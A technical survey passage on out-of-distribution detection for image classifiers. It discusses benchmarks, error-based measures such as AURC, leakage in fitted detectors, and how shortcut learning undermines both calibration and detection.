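Detectors can still be useful, since a system may benefit from catching some unfamiliar inputs even if it misses others. Li and colleagues agree that extensive pretraining over many classes generally helps. In their tests on ImageNet-OOD, MSP caught 17% of the unfamiliar pictures with an 18-layer ResNet (an FPR95 of 83%) and 44% with the largest DINOv2 (an FPR95 of 56%), while rejecting 5% of familiar pictures in both cases.

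Pretraining may improve detection partly because the network has already seen the "unfamiliar" classes. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection on which some networks are pretrained. Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose sharply for those networks while accuracy hardly changed. This improvement is useful in practice, provided that the unfamiliar classes the system will encounter are also in the pretraining data.

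Raising accuracy alone is a less dependable way to improve detection. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks of many designs and found that AUROC rose almost in line with accuracy until accuracy reached about 75% on ImageNet, after which the results varied more. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of a single design, a 50-layer ResNet, trained in different ways. Averaged over 21 detectors, detection first improved as accuracy rose and then got worse.

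Pretraining also helps much more with some inputs than with others. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied classifiers that each cover a single domain, such as birds. A Mahalanobis detector built on a pretrained network had an FPR95 of 1.09% on pictures from outside the domain, but 81.21% on new classes within it. With a bird classifier, such a detector would reject almost every boat but accept most birds of an unknown species. The largest pretrained models still have this weakness. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that they accepted most pictures in a difficult new test set.

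Engineers who know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect can detect it better. The extra class worked for bottles and cans because its training examples included cups. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that information about unfamiliar inputs can improve the boundary between them and familiar ones. But representative examples are often hard to get, as with recordings of defects in industrial machines, so the paper's detector can work with however many are available, including none.

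Even with good examples of unfamiliar inputs, a detector cannot recognise them if the features it uses lack the necessary information. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials, in 264 settings. Every detector that used only familiar data had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance (0.5). Classifiers trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar data averaged only 0.54.

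Flawed benchmarks can also cause poor results, a problem that *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) presents as complementary to the argument of Li and colleagues. In one widely used benchmark, the supposedly unfamiliar pictures included a class that the network had trained on, so detectors lost marks for correctly treating those pictures as familiar. Removing the error raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper treats Li and colleagues' benchmarks as clean, so this flaw does not account for their findings.

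## What detection benchmarks measure

Papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection use different test sets, networks and tuning procedures, so their results are hard to compare. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a standard protocol, which later studies have adopted. But a detector can do well on a standard test and still be of little help in identifying when a classifier is wrong.

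### The OpenOOD protocol

OpenOOD has four standard benchmarks, in which the familiar pictures come from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet or a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Each benchmark pairs them with several datasets of new classes, some that closely resemble the familiar classes (near-OOD) and others that don't (far-OOD). For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near-OOD datasets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show specific objects. The far-OOD datasets show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed about 2,500 pictures from Tiny ImageNet and the scenes dataset because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

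ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to say which new classes are close to them. The researchers therefore grouped the datasets into near and far by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" then means little more than "difficult", and detectors score lower on near datasets partly because of how the datasets were grouped. For CIFAR, the datasets are grouped by content, and the far ones are not always easier. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested six network designs trained on CIFAR-100. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an average AUROC of 0.78 on the near datasets and 0.75 on the far ones.

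Many detectors have settings to tune, such as the cap in ReAct. Earlier researchers often chose these settings on the test pictures, which made their results look too good. OpenOOD provides separate validation pictures, and the unfamiliar ones among them show none of the test classes. Outliers used for training must also exclude the test classes. In the first version of OpenOOD, some training outliers came from those classes, so a network could learn in advance to recognise classes it was supposed to treat as unfamiliar. Genç and colleagues followed the newer protocol when they compared training objectives. They chose between MSP and entropy on the validation pictures and used the test pictures only for the final scores.

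Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and found that none was best on every dataset. They also built a "full-spectrum" version of the benchmark, which adds altered pictures of the familiar classes to those a detector should accept. For example, the system should accept a blurred picture of a dog and label it correctly. This version was a serious challenge for every method. The standard version has no such pictures, so it doesn't penalise a detector for rejecting them.

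### Detecting a shift and detecting an error

Jaeger and colleagues have a more basic objection to the standard test. Papers on OOD detection usually begin with the danger that a classifier will fail without warning, but then measure whether a detector can tell new data from old, without checking which of the classifier's answers were wrong.

One of their examples is a classifier that separates apes from bears. If it receives a picture of an ape of a breed missing from its training set, people can disagree about whether the picture is in-distribution, but they can check whether the classifier answered "ape". The standard test also penalises a detector for rejecting an in-distribution picture that the classifier mislabels, although most users would want that picture rejected.

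Researchers in neighbouring fields do measure errors, mostly on unchanged data. A common measure is the failure AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It can mislead when a method changes the classifier as well as the score. Suppose two classifiers each label the same five pictures and rank their answers from most to least confident. Classifier A gets its third and fifth answers wrong, and classifier B gets only its third wrong. A's failure AUROC is 0.83 and B's is 0.50, no better than guessing, yet B is the better system. If each accepts only its most confident answers, their error rates are equal for any number of pictures up to four, but when they accept all five, A's error rate is 40% and B's is 20%.

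Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend a measure from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. For a threshold $\lambda$ on the score $S(x)$, the coverage is the share of the $n$ pictures that the system accepts, and the risk is the error rate among them:

$$\text{coverage}(\lambda) = \frac{\#\{i : S(x_i) \ge \lambda\}}{n}, \qquad \text{risk}(\lambda) = \frac{\#\{i : S(x_i) \ge \lambda,\ \hat{y}_i \ne y_i\}}{\#\{i : S(x_i) \ge \lambda\}}$$

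The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. The area under it (AURC) is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better. The average risk at the five possible coverages is 0.20 for A and 0.16 for B.

The same reversal occurs with a real method, ConfidNet, which adds a small network to estimate the probability of the correct class. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a better failure AUROC than averaging the softmax output over many runs with dropout. But training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout method had the better AURC, at 0.067 against 0.073 for ConfidNet.

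In their main study, Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from all these fields on six image datasets, using a convolutional network and a pretrained Vision Transformer. The tests included ordinary pictures, 15 kinds of corruption, unseen sub-classes such as new breeds, tissue slides from new hospitals, and new classes. In the new-class tests, they counted every new-class picture as an error and left out pictures from familiar classes that the classifier got wrong. The table gives some results for the Vision Transformer, with AURC multiplied by 1,000.

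| Training data | Test pictures | MSP | Largest logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unseen sub-classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100 | New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |
| Wildlife photographs | New species | 267 | 271 | 360 |

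A softmax score, plain or averaged over dropout runs, was best or close to best in every test except those with new classes. Scores from OOD research outperformed the others mainly on new classes that clearly differed from the familiar ones. Their results were mixed on new classes similar to the familiar ones, as the rows for CIFAR-10 and new species show. No method beat the softmax baseline in every test.

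The two softmax scores can perform very differently, however. On tissue slides from new hospitals, the Vision Transformer had an AURC of 0.063 with plain MSP and 0.304 with dropout. The conclusion that softmax does best therefore doesn't establish which version to use. AURC also weights all coverages equally, including ones a particular user would never choose. Jaeger and colleagues accept that a measure at one chosen coverage may suit some applications better.

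They also found that rounding can make MSP look worse than it is. A very confident network produces many probabilities so close to 1 that a computer stores them as exactly 1, so the detector can no longer rank those pictures. For the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones lowered the AURC from 0.0035 to 0.0010. Some published comparisons may have understated how well MSP performs.

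*One Model, Many Behaviors*, the study of 56 versions of a 50-layer ResNet, shows how much a detector's performance can differ between finding errors and finding unfamiliar pictures. The table gives the average AUROC of three detectors on each task. GRAM checks whether features at many layers vary together as they normally do.

| Detector | Correct against wrong answers, familiar pictures only | Unfamiliar against correctly classified familiar pictures | Unfamiliar against misclassified familiar pictures |
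|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM detects unfamiliar pictures well, but its score doesn't indicate which familiar pictures the network gets wrong. MSP often gives misclassified familiar pictures scores similar to those of unfamiliar ones. The standard test counts this as a fault, but it does no harm if the aim is to catch wrong answers.

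Medical images show a similar trade-off. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested them on images with those features. For an 18-layer ResNet, the Mahalanobis distance detected the rulers with an AUROC of 0.77, while MSP was at chance (0.49). For detecting wrong diagnoses, MSP did slightly better on the skin photographs (0.64 against 0.62) and clearly better on the ultrasound images (0.66 against 0.53).

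Anthony and Kamnitsas also edited the rulers and annotations out of 478 images, and found that an unfamiliar object can raise a network's confidence. They suggest using both kinds of score, first rejecting images with unusual features and then those with low-confidence predictions. In their tests this made the remaining diagnoses more accurate and left fewer images with artefacts, but it rejected more images overall. Some diagnoses were correct only while the ruler was in the picture, and they warn that error-based measures such as the failure AUROC count these as successes.

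### The choice of unfamiliar pictures

Scores also vary greatly with which pictures researchers choose as unfamiliar. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02, a large network with 91.5% accuracy on ImageNet, on many OOD datasets and reported the best result from 21 post-hoc detectors for each dataset. The FPR95, or share of unfamiliar pictures accepted, was 1.2% for photographs of plants, 16.9% for NINCO and 48.2% for the hardest earlier dataset.

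Part of this variation comes from dataset errors, since many supposedly unfamiliar pictures show something from an ImageNet class. Across 11 popular datasets, the average FPR95 was 22.6% on the full versions and 12.2% on hand-checked samples. For a dataset of animal and plant species, it fell from 40.2% on the full version to 15.1% on the hand-checked sample.

Fi-ImageNet-1k, a difficult test set that Rozumnyi and colleagues published in September 2026, uses a different kind of mistake. People checked every picture when ImageNet was collected, but some that passed show none of the 1,000 classes. One labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, another kind of fish. The researchers began with 2,597 validation pictures that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any class. Two annotators examined each one using a language model's description, a reverse image search and examples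 of similar ImageNet classes, and a third helped settle disagreements. They kept 655 pictures of 522 identifiable things outside ImageNet. They excluded 962 that did contain an ImageNet class and 980 that were too uncertain to use.

These pictures come from the same source as the familiar ones, so a detector cannot spot them by a difference in photographic style. The table shows the lowest FPR95 for several kinds of detector. Every row after the first is for SigLIP 2, a vision-language model similar to CLIP.

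| Detector | Lowest FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| Eight networks trained or adapted on ImageNet labels, with 21 post-hoc detectors | 64.4 |
| SigLIP 2, using class names only | 71.8 |
| SigLIP 2 with negative labels from WordNet | 68.9 |
| SigLIP 2 with negative labels from GPT-5.4 | 51.3 |
| SigLIP 2 with both sets of negative labels | 51.2 |
| SigLIP 2 with the true names of the 522 things | 6.0 |

The 64.4% came from DINOv3, a 6.7-billion-parameter network that learned its features from unlabelled pictures. The researchers trained a linear classification layer on top of it and scored pictures by relative Mahalanobis distance with normalised features. The 51.2% came from a model with no training on ImageNet labels, using NegLabel. The researchers extended the list of negative labels by asking GPT-5.4 for 20 things that closely resemble each ImageNet class.

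No one could use the last row in practice, because it requires knowing the unfamiliar classes in advance. But it shows that SigLIP 2 can distinguish most of these pictures when given the right words. In the earlier example of dogs and cats, by contrast, the network's features had lost most of the difference. A longer list of words does not always work better, because different words suit different pictures. Averaged over eight vision-language models, WordNet labels gave an FPR95 of 1.2% on photographs of plants, while GPT-5.4's labels gave 40.4%. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, GPT-5.4's labels did better, with 58.6% against 74.6% for WordNet.

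With 655 pictures, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, which is too small to explain the gap from earlier datasets. But the pictures are unusually hard, since each had already fooled a human checker. The FPR95 of 64.4% is therefore a reasonable indication of the risk from new classes that closely resemble old ones, but a poor estimate for typical unfamiliar inputs. It is also slightly too low, because the researchers picked the best combination using the test results.

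### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

In the earlier example of 10,000 pictures, 100 of them unfamiliar, a detector with an FPR95 of 40% caught 60 of the unfamiliar pictures and raised 495 false alarms. A detector with an FPR95 of 64.4% would catch about 36 and raise the same number of false alarms, so about 7% of the pictures it rejected would be unfamiliar. Of the pictures it accepted, 0.7% would be unfamiliar, compared with 1% without a detector.

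A better detector would not reduce the number of false alarms at this threshold. One with an FPR95 of zero would catch all 100 unfamiliar pictures but still raise 495 false alarms, so only 17% of its rejections would be unfamiliar pictures. To have fewer false alarms, the engineer must accept more than 95% of familiar pictures, which means missing more unfamiliar ones. If half of the 10,000 pictures were unfamiliar, the detector with an FPR95 of 64.4% would catch 1,780 of them and raise 250 false alarms, so 88% of its rejections would be unfamiliar pictures.

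Rejecting the 495 familiar pictures can still be useful, because the classifier may have mislabelled some of them. DINOv3 was right on about 90% of familiar pictures, so it would mislabel roughly 980 of the 9,900, nearly ten times the number of unfamiliar pictures. If the detector rejected familiar pictures regardless of whether their labels were correct, about 50 of the 495 would be mislabelled. A score that separates mislabelled pictures from correctly labelled ones well could catch many more. When unfamiliar pictures are this rare, the detector's ability to find mislabelled familiar ones may matter more to the user than its FPR95.

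### Detectors that learn the test dataset

Some researchers go beyond tuning a setting and train part of the detector on examples of unfamiliar pictures. They usually test it on other pictures from the same OOD dataset. This rules out success by memorising individual pictures, but the detector may have learned to recognise only that dataset. If boats are the only unfamiliar examples used to train a bird classifier's detector, it might reject boats but accept aeroplanes.

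In October 2026, Lee and Kang measured how much this matters. They split each OOD dataset in half and fitted each detector in two ways. In the usual way, they fitted the detector on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other. In the hold-out version, they tested it on the same pictures but took the unfamiliar pictures for fitting only from the other datasets. The gap between the two scores is the part of the result that depends on having seen the test dataset. They ran the comparison on 11 ImageNet networks with five OOD datasets and on six CIFAR-100 designs with six OOD datasets.

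| AUROC | ImageNet: usual | ImageNet: dataset held out | CIFAR-100: usual | CIFAR-100: dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting on unfamiliar pictures | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant, tuned on the designated validation dataset | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| One constant, tuned on the test dataset's other half | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| Linear fit to 13 summary scores | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
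| Linear fit to all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

The detector without fitting computes the Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and compares the smallest distance with the variance of the distances. On CIFAR-100, the linear fit to all features appears far better, with an AUROC of 0.945, but on a dataset not used for fitting its AUROC is 0.747, worse than without fitting. On ImageNet, the linear fit keeps some of its gain on a new dataset. The difference between fitted and new datasets is larger in FPR95, which rises from 26% to 80% on CIFAR-100 and from 5% to 35% on ImageNet.

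Tuning a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation datasets did no harm, even though they are closely related to the test datasets. For example, the ImageNet validation images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies some of the test images. Tuning one constant can capture little of what distinguishes one dataset from another, whereas fitting all the features can capture a lot. Keeping the validation and test classes separate does not prevent this, because images from the same dataset still share other characteristics.

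Ordinary overfitting does not explain the gap. Lee and Kang fitted two detectors to the same numbers, the distances from a picture to each class mean. The first received the distances in class order, so it could learn that pictures from a certain dataset lie near a certain class. The second received them sorted by size, which hides which class each distance belongs to. On CIFAR-100, the gap was 0.168 for the first detector and 0.068 for the second. On all 17 networks, the gap was larger for the first detector.

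For linear detectors, a formula gives the size of the gap. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the average features of OOD dataset $t$ and those of the familiar pictures, measured relative to their normal variation. A detector fitted to dataset $t$ looks for a change in the direction of $\Delta_t$. A detector fitted to the other datasets looks in the direction of their average difference, which lies at an angle $\theta_t$ to $\Delta_t$. If $d'$ is the number of standard deviations between the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, then

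$$d'_{\text{usual}} - d'_{\text{held out}} = \|\Delta_t\|\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

Suppose the length $\|\Delta_t\|$ is 3, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98. For inputs that reveal the classes, the average cosine was 0.42, which would leave the detector with a separation of 1.26 and an AUROC of 0.81. For inputs that hide the classes, the average cosine was 0.91, which would leave a separation of 2.73 and an AUROC of 0.97. On the ImageNet networks, the predicted and measured gaps had a rank correlation of 0.97. An engineer can therefore estimate in advance how much a fitted detector's score will drop, provided that the available datasets are representative of future ones.

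The gap shrank as Lee and Kang added more OOD datasets to the fit, and it was still shrinking when they had added them all, so fitting might be worthwhile with a broad enough collection. They tested two benchmarks and two kinds of fit, so the exact size of the gap may differ for other methods.

### The choice of network

Most researchers develop a detector on one or two standard networks, while engineers use networks trained in many other ways. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tested how much the training method matters by varying only that across 56 networks, all trained on ImageNet. It ran each of 21 detectors on eight OOD datasets.

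Detection rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the standard network, and then fell slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it, so accuracy is almost useless for predicting detection in the upper range. The rise may have more to do with one training method than with accuracy in general. Most of the less accurate networks had gone through adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to cause mistakes and brings the logits closer together.

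The 21 detectors also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Above the standard accuracy, the decline was large for ReAct and for SCALE, which rescales features, but negligible for GRAM. The study links the decline to training techniques such as mixup, which compress the features and increase the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar pictures. ReAct relies on a few features being unusually strong, so it performs worse when training changes those strengths.

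The type of unfamiliar picture accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21%, far more than either the network or the detector on its own. SCALE had the best average rank, at only 5.2 out of 21. Several detectors did best or nearly best on the standard network, where their designers had probably tested them.

The study covers a single design in detail, although a smaller test on Vision Transformers supported its main findings. It describes the leading methods on established benchmarks as a reliable choice for networks with standard training. For other networks, it recommends detectors based on distances or feature statistics, or a new comparison on the network the engineer plans to use.

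## What both checks report when a classifier relies on a shortcut

A classifier that labels a duck correctly because of the lake behind it can be perfectly calibrated, and the picture contains nothing unusual for an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to flag. An example that can be worked out by hand shows how changing the backgrounds affects both checks.

### Background against shape

Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and each picture has only two features. The background matches the label (water behind waterbirds, land behind landbirds) in 95% of training pictures. The visible shape of the bird matches the label in 90%, because some birds are partly hidden. Given the label, the two features are independent.

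A classifier that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. If its confidence is 0.95 on every picture, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. One that uses only the shape is right 90% of the time with confidence 0.90, so its ECE is also zero. An engineer comparing the two on held-out pictures would choose the background classifier because it is more accurate. It also has the lower log loss (0.20 against 0.33), so choosing by a strictly proper score would lead to the same mistake.

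A third classifier combines both features correctly. Water multiplies the odds of a waterbird by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and a waterbird's shape multiplies them by 0.90/0.10 = 9. When the features agree, the odds are 171 to 1 and the confidence is 0.994. When they disagree, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the class that the background indicates, and the confidence is 0.68. This classifier therefore predicts the same class as the background classifier on every picture.

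At a new site, the background matches the label only half the time, while the shape is as reliable as before.

| Features used | Training site: accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | New site: accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Background and shape | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Shape | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

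The background classifier is right on every matching picture and wrong on every mismatched one. Its ECE is zero at the training site because the calibration errors on these two groups cancel. They no longer cancel at the new site, which has more mismatched pictures.

Half the pictures at each site show water, so a detector that uses only the background gets the same distribution of scores at both, and its AUROC for telling the sites apart is exactly 0.5. The same is true of any score computed from the background classifier's logits, so nobody could tell from its unlabelled outputs that accuracy had dropped to 50%.

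A detector that compares the background with the shape does better. The background and shape agree in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of pictures at the training site and in 50% at the new one. Suppose agreement scores 1 and disagreement 0. If each picture from the training site is paired with one from the new site, the training-site picture scores higher in 0.86 × 0.50 = 43% of pairs, and the scores tie in another 50%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.43 + 0.25 = 0.68. No detector limited to these two features can do better. The third classifier's confidence does equally well, because it is lower whenever the features disagree.

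A detector with an AUROC of 0.68 gives little protection. If it must accept 95% of pictures from the training site, it can reject only about a third of the disagreements, chosen at random. It then accepts 82% of pictures from the new site, and the third classifier is right on 59% of those. Rejecting every disagreement would raise that accuracy to 90%, but would also reject half the pictures from the new site and 14% from the training site.

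The detector's score also does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. The same detector would flag the same pictures if it were attached to the shape classifier, even though that classifier is as accurate at the new site as at the old one.

### Scenes without birds

Real networks learn many features at once, so the effect of a shortcut on detection has to be measured. Ming and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds had the matching background. They tested the energy score on unfamiliar pictures that show land or water but no bird, which they call spurious OOD, and on others with neither birds nor those backgrounds. The table gives the FPR95, the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted, with standard deviations over four runs.

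| Unfamiliar pictures (FPR95, %) | 50% matching | 70% matching | 90% matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water without birds | 59.9 ± 12.4 | 74.2 ± 13.1 | 74.4 ± 12.5 |
| Other scenes (iSUN) | 19.7 ± 10.7 | 43.2 ± 12.5 | 57.4 ± 15.5 |
| Other scenes (LSUN) | 22.6 ± 12.1 | 43.3 ± 16.7 | 52.7 ± 13.7 |
| House numbers | 15.3 ± 5.1 | 25.5 ± 8.1 | 43.9 ± 23.8 |

For scenes without birds, the rise from 59.9% to 74.4% is about as large as the spread between runs, so four runs are too few to establish it. The rise is larger for the other pictures, from an average of 19% to 51%. An experiment with coloured digits gives clearer evidence. The network had to tell 0 from 1, and the unfamiliar pictures were other digits on the same coloured backgrounds. FPR95 rose from 5.4% when colour carried no information about the digit to 30.5% when colour predicted the digit 90% of the time.

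The shortcut explains only part of this result. With 50% matching, the background is useless for telling the birds apart, yet the detector still accepted 60% of the scenes without birds. Those scenes resemble the backgrounds of the training pictures, and training never required the network to learn whether a bird is present. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal any of this, because it stayed between 94.7% and 96.9% in all three versions.

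Ming and colleagues also compared five detectors on the networks trained with 70% matching.

| Detector (FPR95, %) | Land and water without birds | Other unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 75 | 48 |
| ODIN | 77 | 34 |
| Energy score | 74 | 37 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69 | 0.8 |
| GRAM | 58 | 0.7 |

The last two use the network's features rather than its outputs. They caught more than 99% of the unfamiliar pictures that lacked the shortcut but still accepted most of those that had it. GRAM's lead on the pictures with the shortcut may not extend to other tasks. In another task, networks classified people's hair as grey or not. Most of the grey-haired people in training were men, and the unfamiliar pictures showed bald men. GRAM accepted 81% of these pictures, while the energy score accepted 71%.

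Five training methods meant to discourage shortcuts barely changed the result. The best lowered the energy score's FPR95 on scenes without birds from 74.2% to 70.8%, a difference well within the spread between runs.

### Why several environments may not be enough

Those training methods compare data from several environments and favour features that have the same relation to the label in every one. Ming and colleagues use a simplified model to show how a shortcut can meet that criterion.

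Let the label $y$ be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The shape features follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_{\text{inv}}$. The background features $z_e$ follow one with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ in each direction, and both $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ can differ between environments. Suppose there are no more environments than background features, and no environment's mean is a combination of the others. Then there is always a direction $p$, a weighted combination of background features, for which

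$$\frac{p^\top \mu_e}{\sigma_e^2} = \beta \quad \text{in every environment}$$

with the same positive $\beta$ throughout. The best weight for this combination is $2\beta$ everywhere, so a method that searches for stable relations can't tell it from a stable feature. Under further conditions, a classifier that uses only this combination even has a lower error in every training environment than one that uses only the shape. The same thing happened in the example above, where the background was the more accurate feature.

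The theorem concerns an input such as a boat, whose shape features favour neither class. If the classes are equally common, the classifier's probability of waterbird is

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(2\beta\, p^\top z_e\bigr)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. A strong enough background can therefore produce any confidence below 1. Take $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma_e = 1$. Pictures of waterbirds then average 1 on the combination $p^\top z_e$, with a standard deviation of 1, and a confidence of 0.99 requires a value of 2.3. About one waterbird picture in ten has a background that strong, so a boat needs only a fairly typical lake.

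The theorem proves that such inputs exist but does not show how common they are. It concerns only the classifier's confidence, so it does not rule out a detector that uses the shape features directly. Such a detector works only if a boat's features are far enough from those of the birds, and in the experiments they were often too close.

Language models have a similar weakness. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that methods for detecting false answers about people got worse as surnames in the training data became better predictors of facts such as birthplace.

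### New objects and bad reasons

A detector should reject a boat on a lake because the object is new, but accept a duck on a lake, even if the classifier labelled it correctly only because of the background. A duck on a forest floor belongs to a known class, so it is not OOD under the definition used by Ming and colleagues. A classifier that relies on backgrounds will still get it wrong, and better detection of boats would not correct that error.

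The two problems are separate, as a detector designed for shortcuts shows. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) proposed SPROD in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. SPROD scores a picture by its distance from the nearest prototype, which is the average of the normalised features of a group of training pictures.

With one prototype per class, the common background dominates the distance to the nearest prototype. Suppose, leaving out normalisation, that one feature is 1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's, and another is 2 for a water background and −2 for land. If 95% of backgrounds match the bird, the waterbird prototype is at (1, 1.8) and the landbird prototype at (−1, −1.8). A boat on water, at (0, 2), is only 1.02 from the waterbird prototype. A waterbird on land, at (1, −2), is 2.01 from the landbird prototype, which is the nearest.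 The detector would therefore reject this bird before it rejected the boat.

SPROD's second stage classifies every training picture by its nearest prototype and gives the misclassified pictures of each class their own prototype. The waterbirds on land are all classified as landbirds at first, so they get a new prototype at (1, −2). The third stage reassigns each picture to the nearest prototype of its own class and recomputes the averages, which changes nothing here. Every bird now coincides with a prototype, and the boat is at a distance of 1 from the nearest one. The method needs class labels but not background labels, because it assumes the misclassified pictures are the ones with the other class's background.

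Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other post-hoc detectors, using a 50-layer ResNet. Nearest neighbours came second on average.

| Familiar classes | AUROC: nearest neighbours | AUROC: SPROD | FPR95 (%): nearest neighbours | FPR95 (%): SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.986 | 0.988 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 0.545 | 0.616 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| City and country cars | 0.911 | 0.974 | 42.5 | 19.0 |
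| Animals in eight settings | 0.797 | 0.821 | 79.9 | 70.1 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 0.774 | 0.853 | 70.4 | 58.0 |
| Average | 0.803 | 0.850 | 58.4 | 49.1 |

The average gains are 4.7 percentage points in AUROC and 9.3 in FPR95. About half the gain in FPR95 comes from the cars. On Waterbirds there was almost no room for improvement, and on CelebA both methods accepted nearly all the bald men as in-distribution.

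An FPR95 below 5% on Waterbirds is far better than the 58% to 77% that Ming and colleagues reported, but much of the difference probably comes from the features. SPROD can use a pretrained network without further training, whereas Ming and colleagues trained theirs on Waterbirds. When Zohrabi and colleagues trained the network further on Waterbirds, detection generally got worse, especially for methods that use features. The choice of score also matters, since using the maximum softmax probability still left 88% of the scenes without birds undetected.

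These results measure how well a detector separates birds from scenes without them. A classifier built on the same features could still label a duck on land as a landbird.

### Networks that share a shortcut

Deep ensembles may also give a warning. If separately trained networks learn different rules, they should disagree on pictures where the rules conflict, which would raise the disagreement score described earlier.

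Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, tested this with handwritten digits. They grouped the digits 1 to 9 into three classes and added a shortcut to some training pictures, colouring either the whole picture according to its class or a single pixel in the corner. They trained ensembles of three small networks and tested them on zeros, a new class with no added colour.

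When every training picture had the full colour shortcut, the networks disagreed almost as much as possible on virtually all the zeros. Each network assigned nearly all its probability to one class, but the class differed between networks. Without a shortcut, the networks' uncertainty varied much more from picture to picture, and few zeros produced full disagreement. A strong shortcut therefore made this new class easier to detect, the opposite of what Ming and colleagues found for scenes without birds. The likely reason is that the zeros lacked the shortcut the networks relied on, whereas the scenes still had it.

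The result was less reassuring when every training picture contained the single coloured pixel. The networks disagreed early in training but began to agree again later. Wimmer and colleagues point out that all the members of an ensemble can come to rely on the same shortcut, which leaves no conflict to measure. In the example with two features, three networks that use only the background have zero disagreement on every picture at both sites.

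Accuracy showed the damage much more directly. On ordinary digits with the colour removed, the ensemble trained without a shortcut was right 97% of the time. Accuracy was 95% when half the training pictures had colour, 67% when 95% of them did, and 41% when all of them did (guessing would give 33%). Leaving colour out of 5% of the training pictures therefore raised accuracy by 26 points. These were tiny networks on an easy task, with three runs per setting, so the exact figures may not hold for larger networks.

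### Chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks to find out what such networks learn. The usual training data combined 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, taken from scientific papers and websites, with about 112,000 X-rays of other patients from one American hospital. Anything that differed between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

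The networks did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Networks trained on a second dataset, with all its X-rays from one Spanish region, showed a similar drop when tested elsewhere, although that dataset had seemed safer. Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, along with the edges of the picture. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

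DeGrave said that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent" (Allen School, 2021). Hospitals mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

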